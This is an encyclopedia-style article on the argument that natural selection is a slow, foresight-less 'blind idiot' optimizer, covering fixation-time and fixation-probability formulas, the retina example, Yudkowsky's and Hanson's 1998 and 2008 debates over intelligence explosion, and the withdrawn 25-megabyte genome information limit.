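# Natural selection as a "blind idiot" optimizer in debates about an intelligence explosion

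## What natural selection does as a search process, and what its weakness is said to show

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that help their carriers reproduce become more common over generations. It produced the human brain without a plan. Since the late 1990s, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that if a slow, unguided process made the brain, engineers who understand what they are building should be able to make something far better, and AI systems that take over the engineering might do so very quickly. The best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and nicknamed evolution the "blind idiot god". The economist Robin Hanson disputed the argument in a public exchange with Yudkowsky in 2008, and others have disputed it since.

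### Variation, inheritance and selection as a search

Biologists often state the conditions for natural selection in the form that Richard Lewontin gave them in 1970. Individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, works through the case of a bird population in which some individuals have long beaks. Let p be the share of birds with a long beak. Let s be the selection coefficient, meaning the reproductive advantage that the long beak gives. When selection is weak,

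dp/dt = s p (1 − p)

where t counts generations. The share follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while the variant is rare, fastest when half the population has it, and slowly again near fixation, the point at which the whole population carries the variant. With s = 0.03, or 3% more offspring, the equation gives about 300 generations for a rise from 1% to 99%.

Many such replacements in a row amount to a search. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured genomes as points on a landscape whose height is fitness, roughly the number of offspring that a genome's carrier can expect. Selection moves a population uphill. Yudkowsky uses the broader term "optimization process" for any process that reliably finds rare, highly ranked outcomes in a large space of possibilities. This definition doesn't require a mind, or even a problem that somebody has posed. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an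 evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025) describes evolution as a gigantic optimization search, but notes that evolution does not strictly provide solutions.

A combination lock shows how different this is from luck. Arthur, adapting an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, takes a lock with 23 letter wheels that opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning every wheel at random once a second would take about 10^25 years on average to open it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait falls to about 10 minutes when the letters have to come right in a fixed order, and to about a minute and a half, by Arthur's formula, when they can come right in any order. For a phrase of L letters from an alphabet of b, random guessing takes b^L tries, the fixed order takes roughly b × L, and the free order takes roughly b × (ln L + 0.58).

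*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) applies the same reasoning to a whole genome. It models 20,000 genes as a word of 20,000 letters, each from an alphabet of 40. More than 10^32,000 such words exist, yet a search that keeps every correct letter needs only about 390 rounds. Selection can work this way because a population keeps a better gene for the eye while a better gene for the liver spreads. Selection is therefore exponentially better than chance, and anyone who calls it weak must mean weak compared with a designer. The models also make selection look more capable than it is in one respect, because they include a target phrase. As Arthur notes, nobody supposes that evolution has a target, and the lock serves only to estimate how long something complex would take to arise from simple beginnings.

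### Why each step must pay off at once

On the lock, a correct letter counts regardless of the letters on the other wheels. But genes often depend on one another, and then the order of changes matters. Arthur illustrates this with the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If the intermediate steps can be any string, four changes are enough (HEAD, TEAD, TAAD, TAID, TAIL). If every step must be an English word, the route takes five (HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), and the third letter has to become an L, though it is an A in HEAD and an I in TAIL. A valid word corresponds to a viable offspring. A person can use TEAD as an intermediate step because they know where it leads, but a lineage that produces the equivalent of TEAD dies out.

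Daniel Weinreich and colleagues measured the effect in 2006 on a gene that helps the bacterium *E. coli* resist an antibiotic. Five mutations together turn a weak version of the gene's enzyme into a highly efficient one, and they can occur in 120 different orders. The team built and tested all 32 combinations of the mutations. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reports that resistance rose at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders. An engineer who wanted the final enzyme would make all five changes together.

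Selection can still build machinery whose parts all depend on each other. Yudkowsky's essay *The Wonder of Evolution*, on the website Read the Sequences, describes how. A simple gene A is slightly useful alone and spreads through the whole population. Gene B is useful only where A is present, but A is now present everywhere, so B spreads too. Then A* arises, a modified A that depends on B. After a few more rounds, removing any one part breaks the whole, although each part was useful when it was added. The process is slow, and evolution can produce only designs that such a chain can reach.

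Natural selection's lack of foresight also affects the mutation rate, which is a setting of the search itself. A higher rate may help a population that will need new adaptations later, but most mutations that have any effect are harmful when they arise. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008) found that on rugged fitness landscapes, which have many peaks and valleys, the rate typically evolves to a low value that does not serve long-term adaptation.

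### Williams, Jacob and Dawkins

These ideas came from biology. The American biologist George Williams (1966), in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the last chapter of *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, held that selection favours a gene only for how well, on average, it produces individuals who pass it on, and that no mechanism exists for the good of the species. Stearns (2011), in *George Christopher Williams*, credits this work with changing how biologists think by showing that selection acts much more effectively on genes and individuals than on groups. Williams's chapter also lists what it calls errors in the organization of the human body, among them the inverted retina and the crossing of the airway with the food passage. These errors serve no function, and only their history explains them. An organ with an old mistake in its layout can still work very well, however, and the same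 chapter quotes the theologian William Paley's description of the eye as the best illustration of how to recognize functional design.

The comparison with engineering comes from *Evolution and Tinkering*, by the French geneticist François Jacob (1977). Jacob observed that an engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, and that a good engineer's product comes close to the best that the technology of the time allows. Evolution is more like a tinkerer who makes a workable object out of whatever lies around. Lungs, for example, began as pouches of the oesophagus in fish that swallowed air in stagnant pools. Jacob also described the human brain as a new cortex on top of older structures that govern emotion, like a jet engine on an old horse cart. Neuroscientists have since largely given up the division of the brain into old and new layers that this picture relied on.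 Even if the picture were accurate, it would be about how well the parts cooperate and would have little bearing on how well the cortex learns.

Dawkins popularized the idea in 1986 with *The Blind Watchmaker*, his reply to Paley's 1802 argument that a watch implies a watchmaker and that living things imply a maker even more strongly. Dawkins wrote that natural selection fills the watchmaker's role with "no vision, no foresight, no sight at all". His debt to Williams is plain from *Foxes in the Snow* (2018), his foreword to a new edition of Williams's book, where he picks that book as the one work of the later twentieth century that belongs beside the classics of evolutionary theory. Yet in *The Blind Watchmaker* Dawkins is full of admiration for what selection made. He set out to explain how an unguided process produces designs good enough to look intended, and a reader could conclude that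 blind search is remarkably strong.

### The brain as a learner

The human genome specifies, in outline, a learning algorithm, which is the procedure by which a brain changes itself in response to experience. People acquire knowledge such as French or chess through that experience and do not inherit it. Jacob described an evolutionary trend in which genetic programs grew more open, so that genes fixed behaviour less rigidly.

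This division of labour changes the size of evolution's task. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, a study in computational complexity, examines theories of how agents choose good actions. Theories that make this choice easy for the brain leave evolution with a problem that no algorithm can reliably solve in a reasonable amount of time. If cognition solves the hard problem instead, evolution has only to select general-purpose problem-solving abilities. The result doesn't show how good those abilities are, but it is awkward for arguments from evolution's weakness, since a weak search is more likely to do a small job well.

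Most current AI models also acquire their abilities by learning, through gradient descent. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out more or less random. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula measures the error E. Calculus then gives the slope of the error with respect to each parameter w, and each parameter moves slightly downhill, from w to w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Like natural selection, gradient descent has no foresight, because it follows only the slope at the current point. But it gets far more information from each step, because it computes a separate correction for every parameter. In evolution, mutations occur regardless of their usefulness, and an organism's whole life yields a single score, its reproductive success. *Novelty and imitation within the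 brain* calls this a one-dimensional bottleneck, which evolution shares with reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards.

### The argument and its three claims

With these terms in place, the argument from evolution's weakness runs as follows.

1. Natural selection is a weak search. It tries changes at random and cannot plan several of them together. In the words of Vladimir Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, in *Stupidity of Evolution*, it can reach only "a very limited area in the design space".
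2. The human brain, including its learning algorithm, is a product of that search.
3. So the brain is probably far from the best design that physics allows.
4. So a better designer could surpass it, perhaps fast. The designer might be a team of engineers. It might also be an AI that improves the process by which it makes further improvements, which is known as recursive self-improvement. A rapid rise in capability driven in this way is an intelligence explosion.

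Few people dispute step 2. The other steps contain three claims that need separate evidence. The inefficiency claim is that evolution gets little improvement out of each trial compared with gradient descent or an engineer. The headroom claim is that the brain's learning algorithm is far worse than the best one physically possible. The speed claim is that deliberate design can close that gap in years or less, although evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to get as far as it did.

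An inefficient search still finds the best solution to an easy problem if it has enough time, so its inefficiency doesn't show that its result can be improved. Suppose a locksmith who knows the phrase sets one of the lock's 23 wheels each second and finishes in 23 seconds. The blind search, which keeps correct letters as they turn up, takes 10 minutes, about 25 times as long. Both end with the same 23 letters, which no designer can improve on.

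The inference from step 1 to step 3 therefore depends on how hard the problem was and how long the search ran. On the simplest fitness landscapes, each mutation adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the others. There is one peak, every step towards it raises fitness, and the lock is a fair model. Harder landscapes favour Yudkowsky's conclusion. Wright worried that a population could get stuck on a low peak, with every route to a higher one leading down first. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, showed that on many landscapes the time to find a new function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even where broad slopes lead towards it. Evolution can also be slow on a landscape with a single peak. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, described single-peaked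 landscapes with n genes on which an upward path of fewer than n steps leads to the top from every point. Yet the expected path of a population that takes beneficial mutations as they come grows faster than any power of n. On those landscapes, a designer with a map would reach the top in far fewer steps, while evolution would leave most of the climb undone.

Nobody knows whether landscapes like Kaznatcheev's occur in nature, as Srivastava and colleagues caution. Some of the largest landscapes that biologists have measured seem easier to climb. The landscape of the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase is highly rugged, but uphill paths lead to its high peaks from essentially the same very large region of starting points. These measurements cover small pieces of a genome. Biologists have nothing comparable for the genes that build a brain, so only evidence about brains and artificial learners, not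 landscape theory, can show whether the brain's learning algorithm is near a peak.

Better learners than the ones evolution produced could be possible even if natural selection were an efficient search. Selection favors genes that become more common in later generations, and it favors learning ability only so far as that helps the genes spread. Williams pointed out that many traits fall short of their ideal because other adaptations compete with them. A perfectly efficient search for traits that maximize offspring could settle on a mediocre learner if better learning meant fewer offspring overall.

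A large gap between current designs and the best possible one does not show how to close it or how long that would take. Someone who faces the lock without knowing the phrase may be quite sure that a better setting exists and be no closer to finding it. To support an intelligence explosion, the argument must also assume that each gain in an AI's ability makes the next gain easier to find, or at least that the difficulty does not grow faster than the ability.

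## 1998 to 2007: Yudkowsky's case that evolution is slow and lacks foresight

### The exchange on the Extropians mailing list

Ten years before their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over the same question on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits. The exchange grew out of a project that Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He had invited 34 people to comment on mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of a "singularity", a point at which machines smarter than people make the future unpredictable. Thirteen commented, Vinge responded, and anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

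Max More, one of the participants, expected human-level AI but doubted that vastly superhuman AI would follow at once. Yudkowsky answered with the idea of a "seed AI", an AI that rewrites its own code. As it became more intelligent, it could make its code more efficient, which would make it more intelligent still on the same hardware. Past some point, each gain would be large enough to produce the next.

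Hanson (1998) asked in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* what could support such a forecast other than earlier cases of growing intelligence. He argued that humans had long been improving themselves, if one counts their knowledge and social organization. Smarter creatures make any given improvement more easily, but they have already used up the easiest ones. Growth is also social, because the whole world economy improves together. Most growth comes from many small improvements, because easy big wins are very rare.

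Yudkowsky (1998) rejected the comparison in a reply the same day. He argued that evolution ("B") optimized something other than itself, humans ("A"), whereas a seed AI ("C") would optimize itself. He accepted Hanson's picture of small improvements for human genetic evolution, but only over the past 50,000 years. On longer scales he saw punctuated equilibrium, in which species stay stable for ages and then change quickly, and gave the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, as an example. He expected AI to develop the same way, through breakthroughs and bottlenecks.

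Hanson disputed both points in a message of 10 September. He argued that cultures already improve themselves, because they choose what adults teach the young. He also argued that the historical leaps were in the rate of growth rather than the level reached, since the number of Cro-Magnons did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky replied that evolution made humans smarter, and smarter humans built up culture and population, but their intelligence did not improve evolution or itself. For a seed AI he wrote y′ = P(y), where y is the AI's ability and P(y) is the progress that this ability makes possible.

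The 1998 argument depended mainly on feedback. Evolution mattered because it did not get better at designing brains as the brains improved, and a fast but unchanging process would have supported the argument equally well. The equation also does not determine how fast ability grows. If P(y) = k y^a, with k a constant, then a = 1 gives exponential growth, and any a above 1 makes y infinite after a finite time. With a below 1, ability keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. Hanson's point about easy wins is a reason a could be low. Yudkowsky did not rely on the equation, and offered to bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it. He based his forecast on a design of his own, which nobody had tested.

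Yudkowsky cited a new model by the biologist Allen Orr, in which adaptation to a changed environment takes a few large mutations and many more small ones. Hanson noted that the model assumes a sudden change in what is optimal, followed by no change at all. If the environment merely changes faster at some times than at others, the large mutations no longer appear. Later that month Hanson repeated that an AI would sensibly try its easiest and most promising ideas first, so its remaining problems would get harder as its skill grew. Hanson quotes Yudkowsky's reply that this was the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. But Yudkowsky still expected each version of an AI either to reach its full potential within hours or to bog down for centuries.

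### Evolved and designed minds

Yudkowsky's chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, in print 2007) gave the comparison a firmer basis in genetics. It describes evolution as design and testing with zero intelligence. Mutations alter the genetic text at its lowest level, and selection tests the results only under conditions that an organism's ancestors met.

According to the chapter, evolution "never refactors its code". Refactoring a program means reorganizing its structure without changing what it does. The chapter's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Several words are therefore redundant, and one of them could stand for a new amino acid. But a mutation that reassigned the word would alter proteins throughout the organism, because the word occurs throughout the genome. The change could work only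 if every occurrence switched to a synonym at the same time.

The chapter is less dismissive of evolution's products than the later posts. Yudkowsky expects the human design to contain an enormous number of small optimizations, and he estimates that evolution put more total design effort into the brain's simpler levels than a programming team could. He looks for faults at the higher levels, because he puts the age of deliberate reasoning in its modern form at 100,000 years at most, which has given the older parts of the brain little time to adapt to it. This makes the headroom claim more specific, but harder to apply to the brain's learning algorithm. Humans share much of that algorithm with other mammals, so it should be among the brain's better parts if ancient adaptations are better optimized than recent ones.

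The chapter also restates the contrast between "A" and "C" as one between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a *weakly* self-improving process, an unchanging improver works on a growing store of material, as human brains have worked on culture. In 2008 Yudkowsky described this unchanging improver as a "protected" meta level. In a *strongly* self-improving process, the gains also make the improver better. Whether Hanson's objection about culture survives this distinction depends on whether the improver is the brain alone, which has changed little since the Stone Age, or the brain together with writing, mathematics and universities, which has changed considerably.

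The chapter is more cautious about timing than the 1998 messages. Yudkowsky wrote that an early seed AI would be weak and that its programmers would do most of the work. He also wrote that self-improvement could not turn an unintelligent program into an intelligent one, and that the pace of human cultural progress sets neither a minimum nor a maximum speed for a seed AI.

### The blind idiot god and the backward retina

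In November 2007 Yudkowsky explained evolution to general readers in a series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he then shared with Hanson. *An Alien God* starts with Paley's argument that apparent design implies a designer. Foxes look built to catch rabbits and rabbits look built to escape foxes, which would make no sense if one planner had designed both, but each breeding population has its own evolutionary process. The post concludes that if this process were a god, it would be Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Yudkowsky wrote that he liked having a creator he could outwit.

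*Thou Art Godshatter*, another post in the series, applies the idea to human motives. Rewards for food and sex evolved long before any animal could reason that it needed them to have descendants, and reasoning was added on top of those rewards. An engineer would have replaced them with the single goal of having descendants and let the brain work out the need for food and sex. Evolution instead left humans with desires they can satisfy while using birth control. The post calls evolution "stupid in an absolute sense", but its example is about what brains pursue and has little bearing on how well they learn.

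Both posts use the human retina as an example of bad design. The light-sensitive cells, or photoreceptors, lie at the back of the retina. The nerves run in front of them and leave through a hole, which causes the blind spot. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* explains that in squid and their relatives, light reaches the photoreceptors directly. *An Alien God* argues that evolution cannot correct the human layout because no single mutation both reverses the cells and reroutes the nerves, and an animal with only half of the change would be blind.

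Later work supports this history. *Neuroscience needs evolution* traces the layout to the embryo, where photoreceptors once pointed outward from a flat sheet of tissue and ended up facing inward when the sheet folded into a tube. The ancestors in which this happened were almost transparent, so the change did them no harm. Reversing the cells later would have wrecked the rest of the process that wires an embryo's visual system. *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* proposes a longer history, in which the retina is a modified version of an older eye in the middle of the head.

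The retina's layout is a weaker example of a design that harms vision than Yudkowsky supposed. Funnel-shaped support cells called Müller cells cross the retina in the direction of the light, each attached to one cone and a few rods, the two types of photoreceptor. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* reports that these cells can transmit light through the layers in front of the photoreceptors. Yong, a science journalist, described them in *Living optic fibres bypass the retina's incompetent design* (2009) as a way around a structural flaw. *Mitochondria as microlenses in the eye* adds that the energy-producing bodies inside cones help to focus light, although they might be expected to scatter it. The layout also places photoreceptors against the tissue that supplies them. According to *Macular Pigment and Its Contribution to Vision*, they need this contact because their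 light-sensitive ends wear out so fast that they must be renewed every 10 days.

Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is our retina really upside down?*, argue that the inverted design has many notable benefits, which evolution might never have exploited had the retina started the other way round. Others still regard it as a flaw. Lents (2023), in *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina*, grants that vertebrate eyes are more advanced than squid eyes in many ways, but does not accept that the inversion is the reason. Comparing the two eyes directly cannot settle the question, because a squid has only one type of photoreceptor and a vertebrate retina also contains neurons that process the image.

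The retina is therefore good evidence that evolution can get locked into a layout, but not that the result performs badly. Selection could not turn the photoreceptors around, but it improved nearly everything about them that it could change one step at a time. This fits the 2002 chapter's account of many small optimizations inside an inherited structure better than it fits the image of an idiot god.

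### How long a gene takes to spread

Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, from 3 November 2007, puts numbers on the slowness. For a gene variant with selection coefficient s in a population of N, it gives

generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

With a 3% advantage (s = 0.03) and a population of 100,000 (N), the result is 768 generations, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. With the same advantage in a population of 500,000, it is 875 generations. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million, it is 2,763 generations.

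The formula follows from the equation for the spread of long beaks, dp/dt = s p (1 − p). Its solution gives the time from a share p₀ to a share p₁ as

t = (1/s) ln [ p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)) ]

A new mutation starts in one individual, so p₀ = 1/N. The spread is nearly complete when one individual still lacks it, so p₁ = 1 − 1/N. Substituting these values gives 2 ln(N − 1)/s, which is practically the same as the formula in the post. The rise from 1% to 99% takes only about 306 of the 768 generations. For the other 460 or so, the variant's frequency is below 1% or above 99%.

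Most useful mutations never get that far, because their first few carriers may leave no offspring by bad luck. The post gives the probability of fixation as 2s, a result of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane from 1927. Let π be the probability that a new mutation escapes loss, and let each copy leave 1 + s copies on average, with random variation. The mutation disappears only if the line of every one of those copies disappears, so

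1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π)

and for small s the solution is close to π = 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage thus has about a 6% chance. *Seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways*, a later discussion on the website LessWrong, points out that the rule holds only for small advantages in large populations. Its fuller formula gives 5.8% here, so the error is slight.

The wait for a beneficial mutation that survives can be longer than the time it takes to spread. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, a particular mutation appears about once in 100 generations. Each time, it has a 6% chance of taking hold, so the wait averages about 1,700 generations, and the spread takes another 921. In a population of a billion, the wait would be less than two generations and the spread about 1,380. The speed of evolution therefore depends heavily on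 the organism, and large animals with small populations are among the slowest cases.

The post also estimates how long the process described in *The Wonder of Evolution* would take, in which gene B depends on gene A and a modified A then depends on B. Suppose B gives a 5% advantage to animals that carry A and none to the rest. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%, so A must become common before B is likely to spread. The post allows about a thousand generations for each step, so a hundred steps in strict sequence would take 2.5 million years, again at 25 years per generation.

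The wait is shorter than this suggests, because B can begin to spread well before A is universal. A reply in the comments under *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* accepts that B would come under significant selection once half the population had A, but doesn't say how long that takes. The equation above gives 384 generations, half the total of 768. B's average advantage is then 2.5%, and its chance of fixation is about 5%. The overlap might halve the total time for the hundred steps, but they would still take more than a million years.

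Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon. The programmer can make a part now because another part will need it later, change several parts together, learn from a single test, and look for a fault where it is likely to be. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't fully know how people do this. The comparison is fair in that no programmer needs thousands of generations of failed programs, but it understates the time involved, because the afternoon's work draws on years of training and on languages and tools that thousands of other people built. This was Hanson's point in 1998 about growth being social.

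### Selection on many genes at once

Both formulas apply to a single new mutation. A real population already contains a great deal of variation, and selection can act on it without waiting for new mutations. If 100 individuals carry a variant when it becomes useful, and each copy has a 6% chance of founding a lasting line, the chance of losing them all is about 0.2%. A variant that starts at 10% frequency and has a 3% advantage reaches 90% in about 146 generations. Traits such as body size depend on many genes of small effect, so they can change a lot before any one of those genes reaches fixation.

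Yudkowsky had allowed for part of this in 2002. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* says that 50,000 to 100,000 years is enough to select among existing differences of degree, but hardly enough to build complex new machinery. It gives the example of an eye that needs five genes. If each gene occurs independently in 20% of the population, only 1 individual in 3,125 has all five.

Sexual reproduction makes such combinations easier to establish than the A-then-B story implies. The essay *Evolution* presents a theorem from the paper *Satisfiability and Evolution*. The theorem treats n genes as yes-or-no variables and gives a small advantage to every individual whose genes together satisfy some rule. If recombination shuffles parents' genes in their offspring, the whole population almost surely ends up satisfying the rule. The required population size and number of generations grow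 only as a power of n and of 1/q, where q is the share of individuals that initially satisfy the rule.

For the five-gene eye, 1/q is 3,125, so selection could in principle establish all five genes together, though a power of 3,125 can still be very large. With a hundred genes at 20% each, 1/q is about 10^70 and the guarantee is worthless. The theorem also assumes that all the variants already exist. Recombination weakens the claim that parts must arrive one at a time, but it does not let evolution produce a hundred matching parts together, as a programmer can.

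### Lack of foresight, local traps and slowness

Natural selection lacks foresight because of how it works, but this limits it less than the word "blind" suggests. The 2002 chapter notes that some genes come to control whole structures, so that one mutation can produce a coordinated change. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, argue that sex shifts selection towards gene variants that perform well in many different combinations. Such variants are more likely to fit with later ones, even without foresight. Blind variation also has one advantage over design. A reader of the 2007 post quoted the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who pointed out that evolution can find solutions no human engineer would have thought of, because random changes do not depend on an engineer's intelligence.

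The evidence for local traps is strong in particular cases, such as the direction of the photoreceptors and the antibiotic-resistance gene that Weinreich's team studied. A trap shows that evolution cannot reach some other designs, but not that those designs are much better. With the retina, the difference may be small or may even favor the inherited layout. The posts identify no comparable trap for the brain's learning algorithm, and *Evolutions Are Stupid* says that nobody has a good way to calculate how efficient human intelligence is. Its formulas describe the process that made the brain, so they support the claim that evolution is inefficient but leave open how much headroom exists above human intelligence.

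Slowness has the best support of the three, at least for single new mutations in large animals. But it adds the least to the case for an intelligence explosion, because a slow search can still find a very good design given enough time. Engineers can also run the same kind of search much faster. One reader objected that random variation may be worth using if each test takes little enough effort, as it does on a computer. Yudkowsky replied that such programs do well on small problems and fail on larger ones, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. This reply concerns the difficulty of searching without foresight, which faster trials do not remove. The following day he tried to express evolution's slowness as a fixed limit of one bit of information per generation.

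## The failed calculation of how much information evolution can store

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, published on 4 November 2007, Yudkowsky argued that copying errors limit how much useful information a genome can hold. He was answering the objection that natural selection has had 3.85 billion years to work, which might make up for its slowness. Once a species reaches the limit, he argued, new useful DNA can only replace old useful DNA, so more time brings no net gain. He calculated a limit of 25 megabytes for mammals, but the calculation failed when he tested it on a computer.

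### From 16 children to 25 megabytes

The calculation starts from the number of offspring that die. Suppose two parents have 16 children on average. If the population stays the same size, only 2 of the 16 go on to reproduce, so selection picks one child in eight. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, and three halvings reduce eight to one, so selection supplies at most 3 bits. For n children per couple, the limit is

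log₂(n/2) bits per generation

which gives 1 bit for four children. Many mammals have more than four, but luck also decides which ones survive, and Yudkowsky took 1 bit as a rough figure for mammals. This is the limit for the whole gene pool, so all the gene variants under selection have to share it. He took the idea from a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, a researcher later at University College London.

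Yudkowsky then asked how many deaths it takes to keep a gene intact. Biologists have a rule for this, "one mutation, one death", which goes back to Haldane in 1937. Suppose copying errors create a harmful mutation at rate u, and the mutation kills a share s of its carriers in each generation. It becomes more common until deaths remove copies as fast as errors add them. Its frequency is then u/s, so it kills a share s × (u/s) = u of the population in each generation, whatever the value of s. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 individuals before it kills one. Maintaining a minor gene therefore takes as many deaths as maintaining a vital one.

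Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation. A genome with G useful bases thus picks up about G × 10^-8 harmful errors each time a parent passes it on. A couple with four children can lose two of them, or one death per survivor. If each death removes one error, the species can tolerate about one new error per genome, so

G × 10^-8 ≤ 1, and therefore G ≤ 10^8

Each base is one of four letters, which makes it worth 2 bits. The limit is 2 × 10^8 bits, or 25 million bytes.

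The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so only about 3% of it could matter. Yudkowsky concluded that nearly all the rest was junk. He also thought that animals had probably reached the limit within 100 million generations of the first multicellular life, and had exchanged old complexity for new ever since. Biologists have made similar arguments. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) starts from 70 to 150 new mutations per person and a tolerable rate of about one harmful mutation per generation, so at most 1% of the genome can be essential. It then raises the figure to about 10%, because in newer models a population can sustain several slightly harmful mutations per generation.

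A limit of 25 megabytes would have mattered for the argument about AI, but it could have supported either side. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that either it should be easier than people think for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, or 25 megabytes is enough for almost anything.

### How the calculation failed

Aaronson also pointed out that a genome with an error-correcting code could hold far more than 10^8 useful bases. John von Neumann had shown in the 1950s that a computer of any size can work with unreliable parts, provided the error rate stays below a threshold and the computer stores its data in such a code. Aaronson thought it unlikely that evolution had found one.

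A reader called Cyan raised a more damaging objection by citing the British physicist David MacKay. MacKay modelled a genome as G bits, each either good or bad, and let the half of the population with the most good bits breed. The population gains at most about 1 bit per generation without recombination, but around √G bits with it, or 10,000 for a genome of 10^8 bits. Recombination also raises the size of the largest genome that selection can maintain from on the order of 1/m bits to 1/m², where m is the chance of an error per bit.

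Yudkowsky found this "disturbingly persuasive" and wrote a short program to check it. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, recombination was random, and the fitter half of the population survived. With a mutation probability (m) of 0.1, his argument predicted that selection would maintain 10 bits, but the program maintained 20. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote it to run faster and simulated 1,000 individuals with 1,000 bits each. The number of good bits grew in proportion to 1/m², as MacKay's theory predicted. With m = 0.005, the population maintained about 947 bits, while Yudkowsky's argument predicted 1/m, or 200.

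Another reader replaced sex with cloning in Yudkowsky's program. The simulated population then maintained 6 bits at a mutation probability of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025. Capacity roughly doubled each time the mutation rate halved, as Yudkowsky's argument implied, so the argument was about right for organisms that clone themselves. It failed for sexual organisms because of recombination.

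A later summary on the wiki of LessWrong explains the mistake. Even if each mutation leads to a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals with the most mutations are the likeliest to lose the competition to reproduce. Suppose individuals carry N harmful mutations on average. Recombination shuffles the mutations almost independently, so the number varies between individuals with a standard deviation of about √N. In a bell curve, the mean of the better half lies 0.8 standard deviations from the overall mean. If only the better half breeds, selection removes about 0.8√N mutations per individual in each generation. Copying adds mG, where m is now the error rate per base and G the number of useful bases. The two balance when

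mG = 0.8√N, or N = (mG/0.8)²

If all 3 billion human bases mattered, each genome would pick up 30 new errors per generation, and the total would level off at about 1,400, leaving the genome almost intact. The share of faulty bases, N/G, stays small until the genome size G approaches 1/m², where m is the mutation rate per base per generation. For mammals, 1/m² is 10^16 bases.

Cloning removes the shuffling, so a clone's offspring differ only by their new mutations, about mG each, and the standard deviation in their number of errors is about √(mG). Selection can remove roughly √(mG) errors per generation, while copying adds mG. Selection therefore falls behind once mG exceeds 1, which is Yudkowsky's original limit.

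Both the simulation and this derivation assume that the worse half of the population never breeds. In nature, luck plays a large part in which organisms breed, so selection removes fewer mutations than the formula implies.

Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and withdrew his own 25-megabyte limit. He asked readers to cite only Williams's arguments and the Human Genome Project's finding of fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes. He still thought that a gain of around one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution, and he saw no reason to think that a dog is more complex than a dinosaur. Wei Dai replied that useful mutations may simply be rare, in which case the slow pace is little evidence of a limit. The gene count is also weak evidence, because most of the conserved sequence in humans does not code for proteins (Hledík 2024, *Genetic information and biological optimization*).

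### Worden's defence of the 1-bit limit

MacKay's result also contradicted the 1995 paper from which Yudkowsky had taken the speed limit. Worden (2022) defended the limit in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to that paper, and called MacKay's model irrelevant to any living species.

Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Worden counts information in observable traits. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. MacKay counts good bits in the genome. Wei Dai showed with a puzzle how far such measures can diverge. A student who knows none of the answers to 10,000 true-or-false questions has an expected score of 5,000. A friend who has seen the answers can send the student one bit. Using it to reveal one answer raises the expected score by half a point. If the friend instead reveals whether "true" or "false"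 is the more common answer, and the student gives that answer to every question, the expected score rises by about 40. That bit slightly improves the odds on every question. A population can improve in the same way, through slight shifts at thousands of places in the genome.

Worden's main objection is that MacKay adds up the effects of genes. A chain of chemical reactions stops if a single enzyme fails, so Worden argues that fitness is at least a product of the genes' contributions, which is zero if any one of them is zero. The difference between a sum and a product matters less than he suggests, because only the ranking of individuals counts in MacKay's model. If every good gene multiplies the number of offspring by the same factor, individuals rank exactly as they would in a sum. The objection is stronger where a change helps in one genome and harms in another, as with the antibiotic-resistance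 mutations that Weinreich's team tested. Recombination can then break up good combinations.

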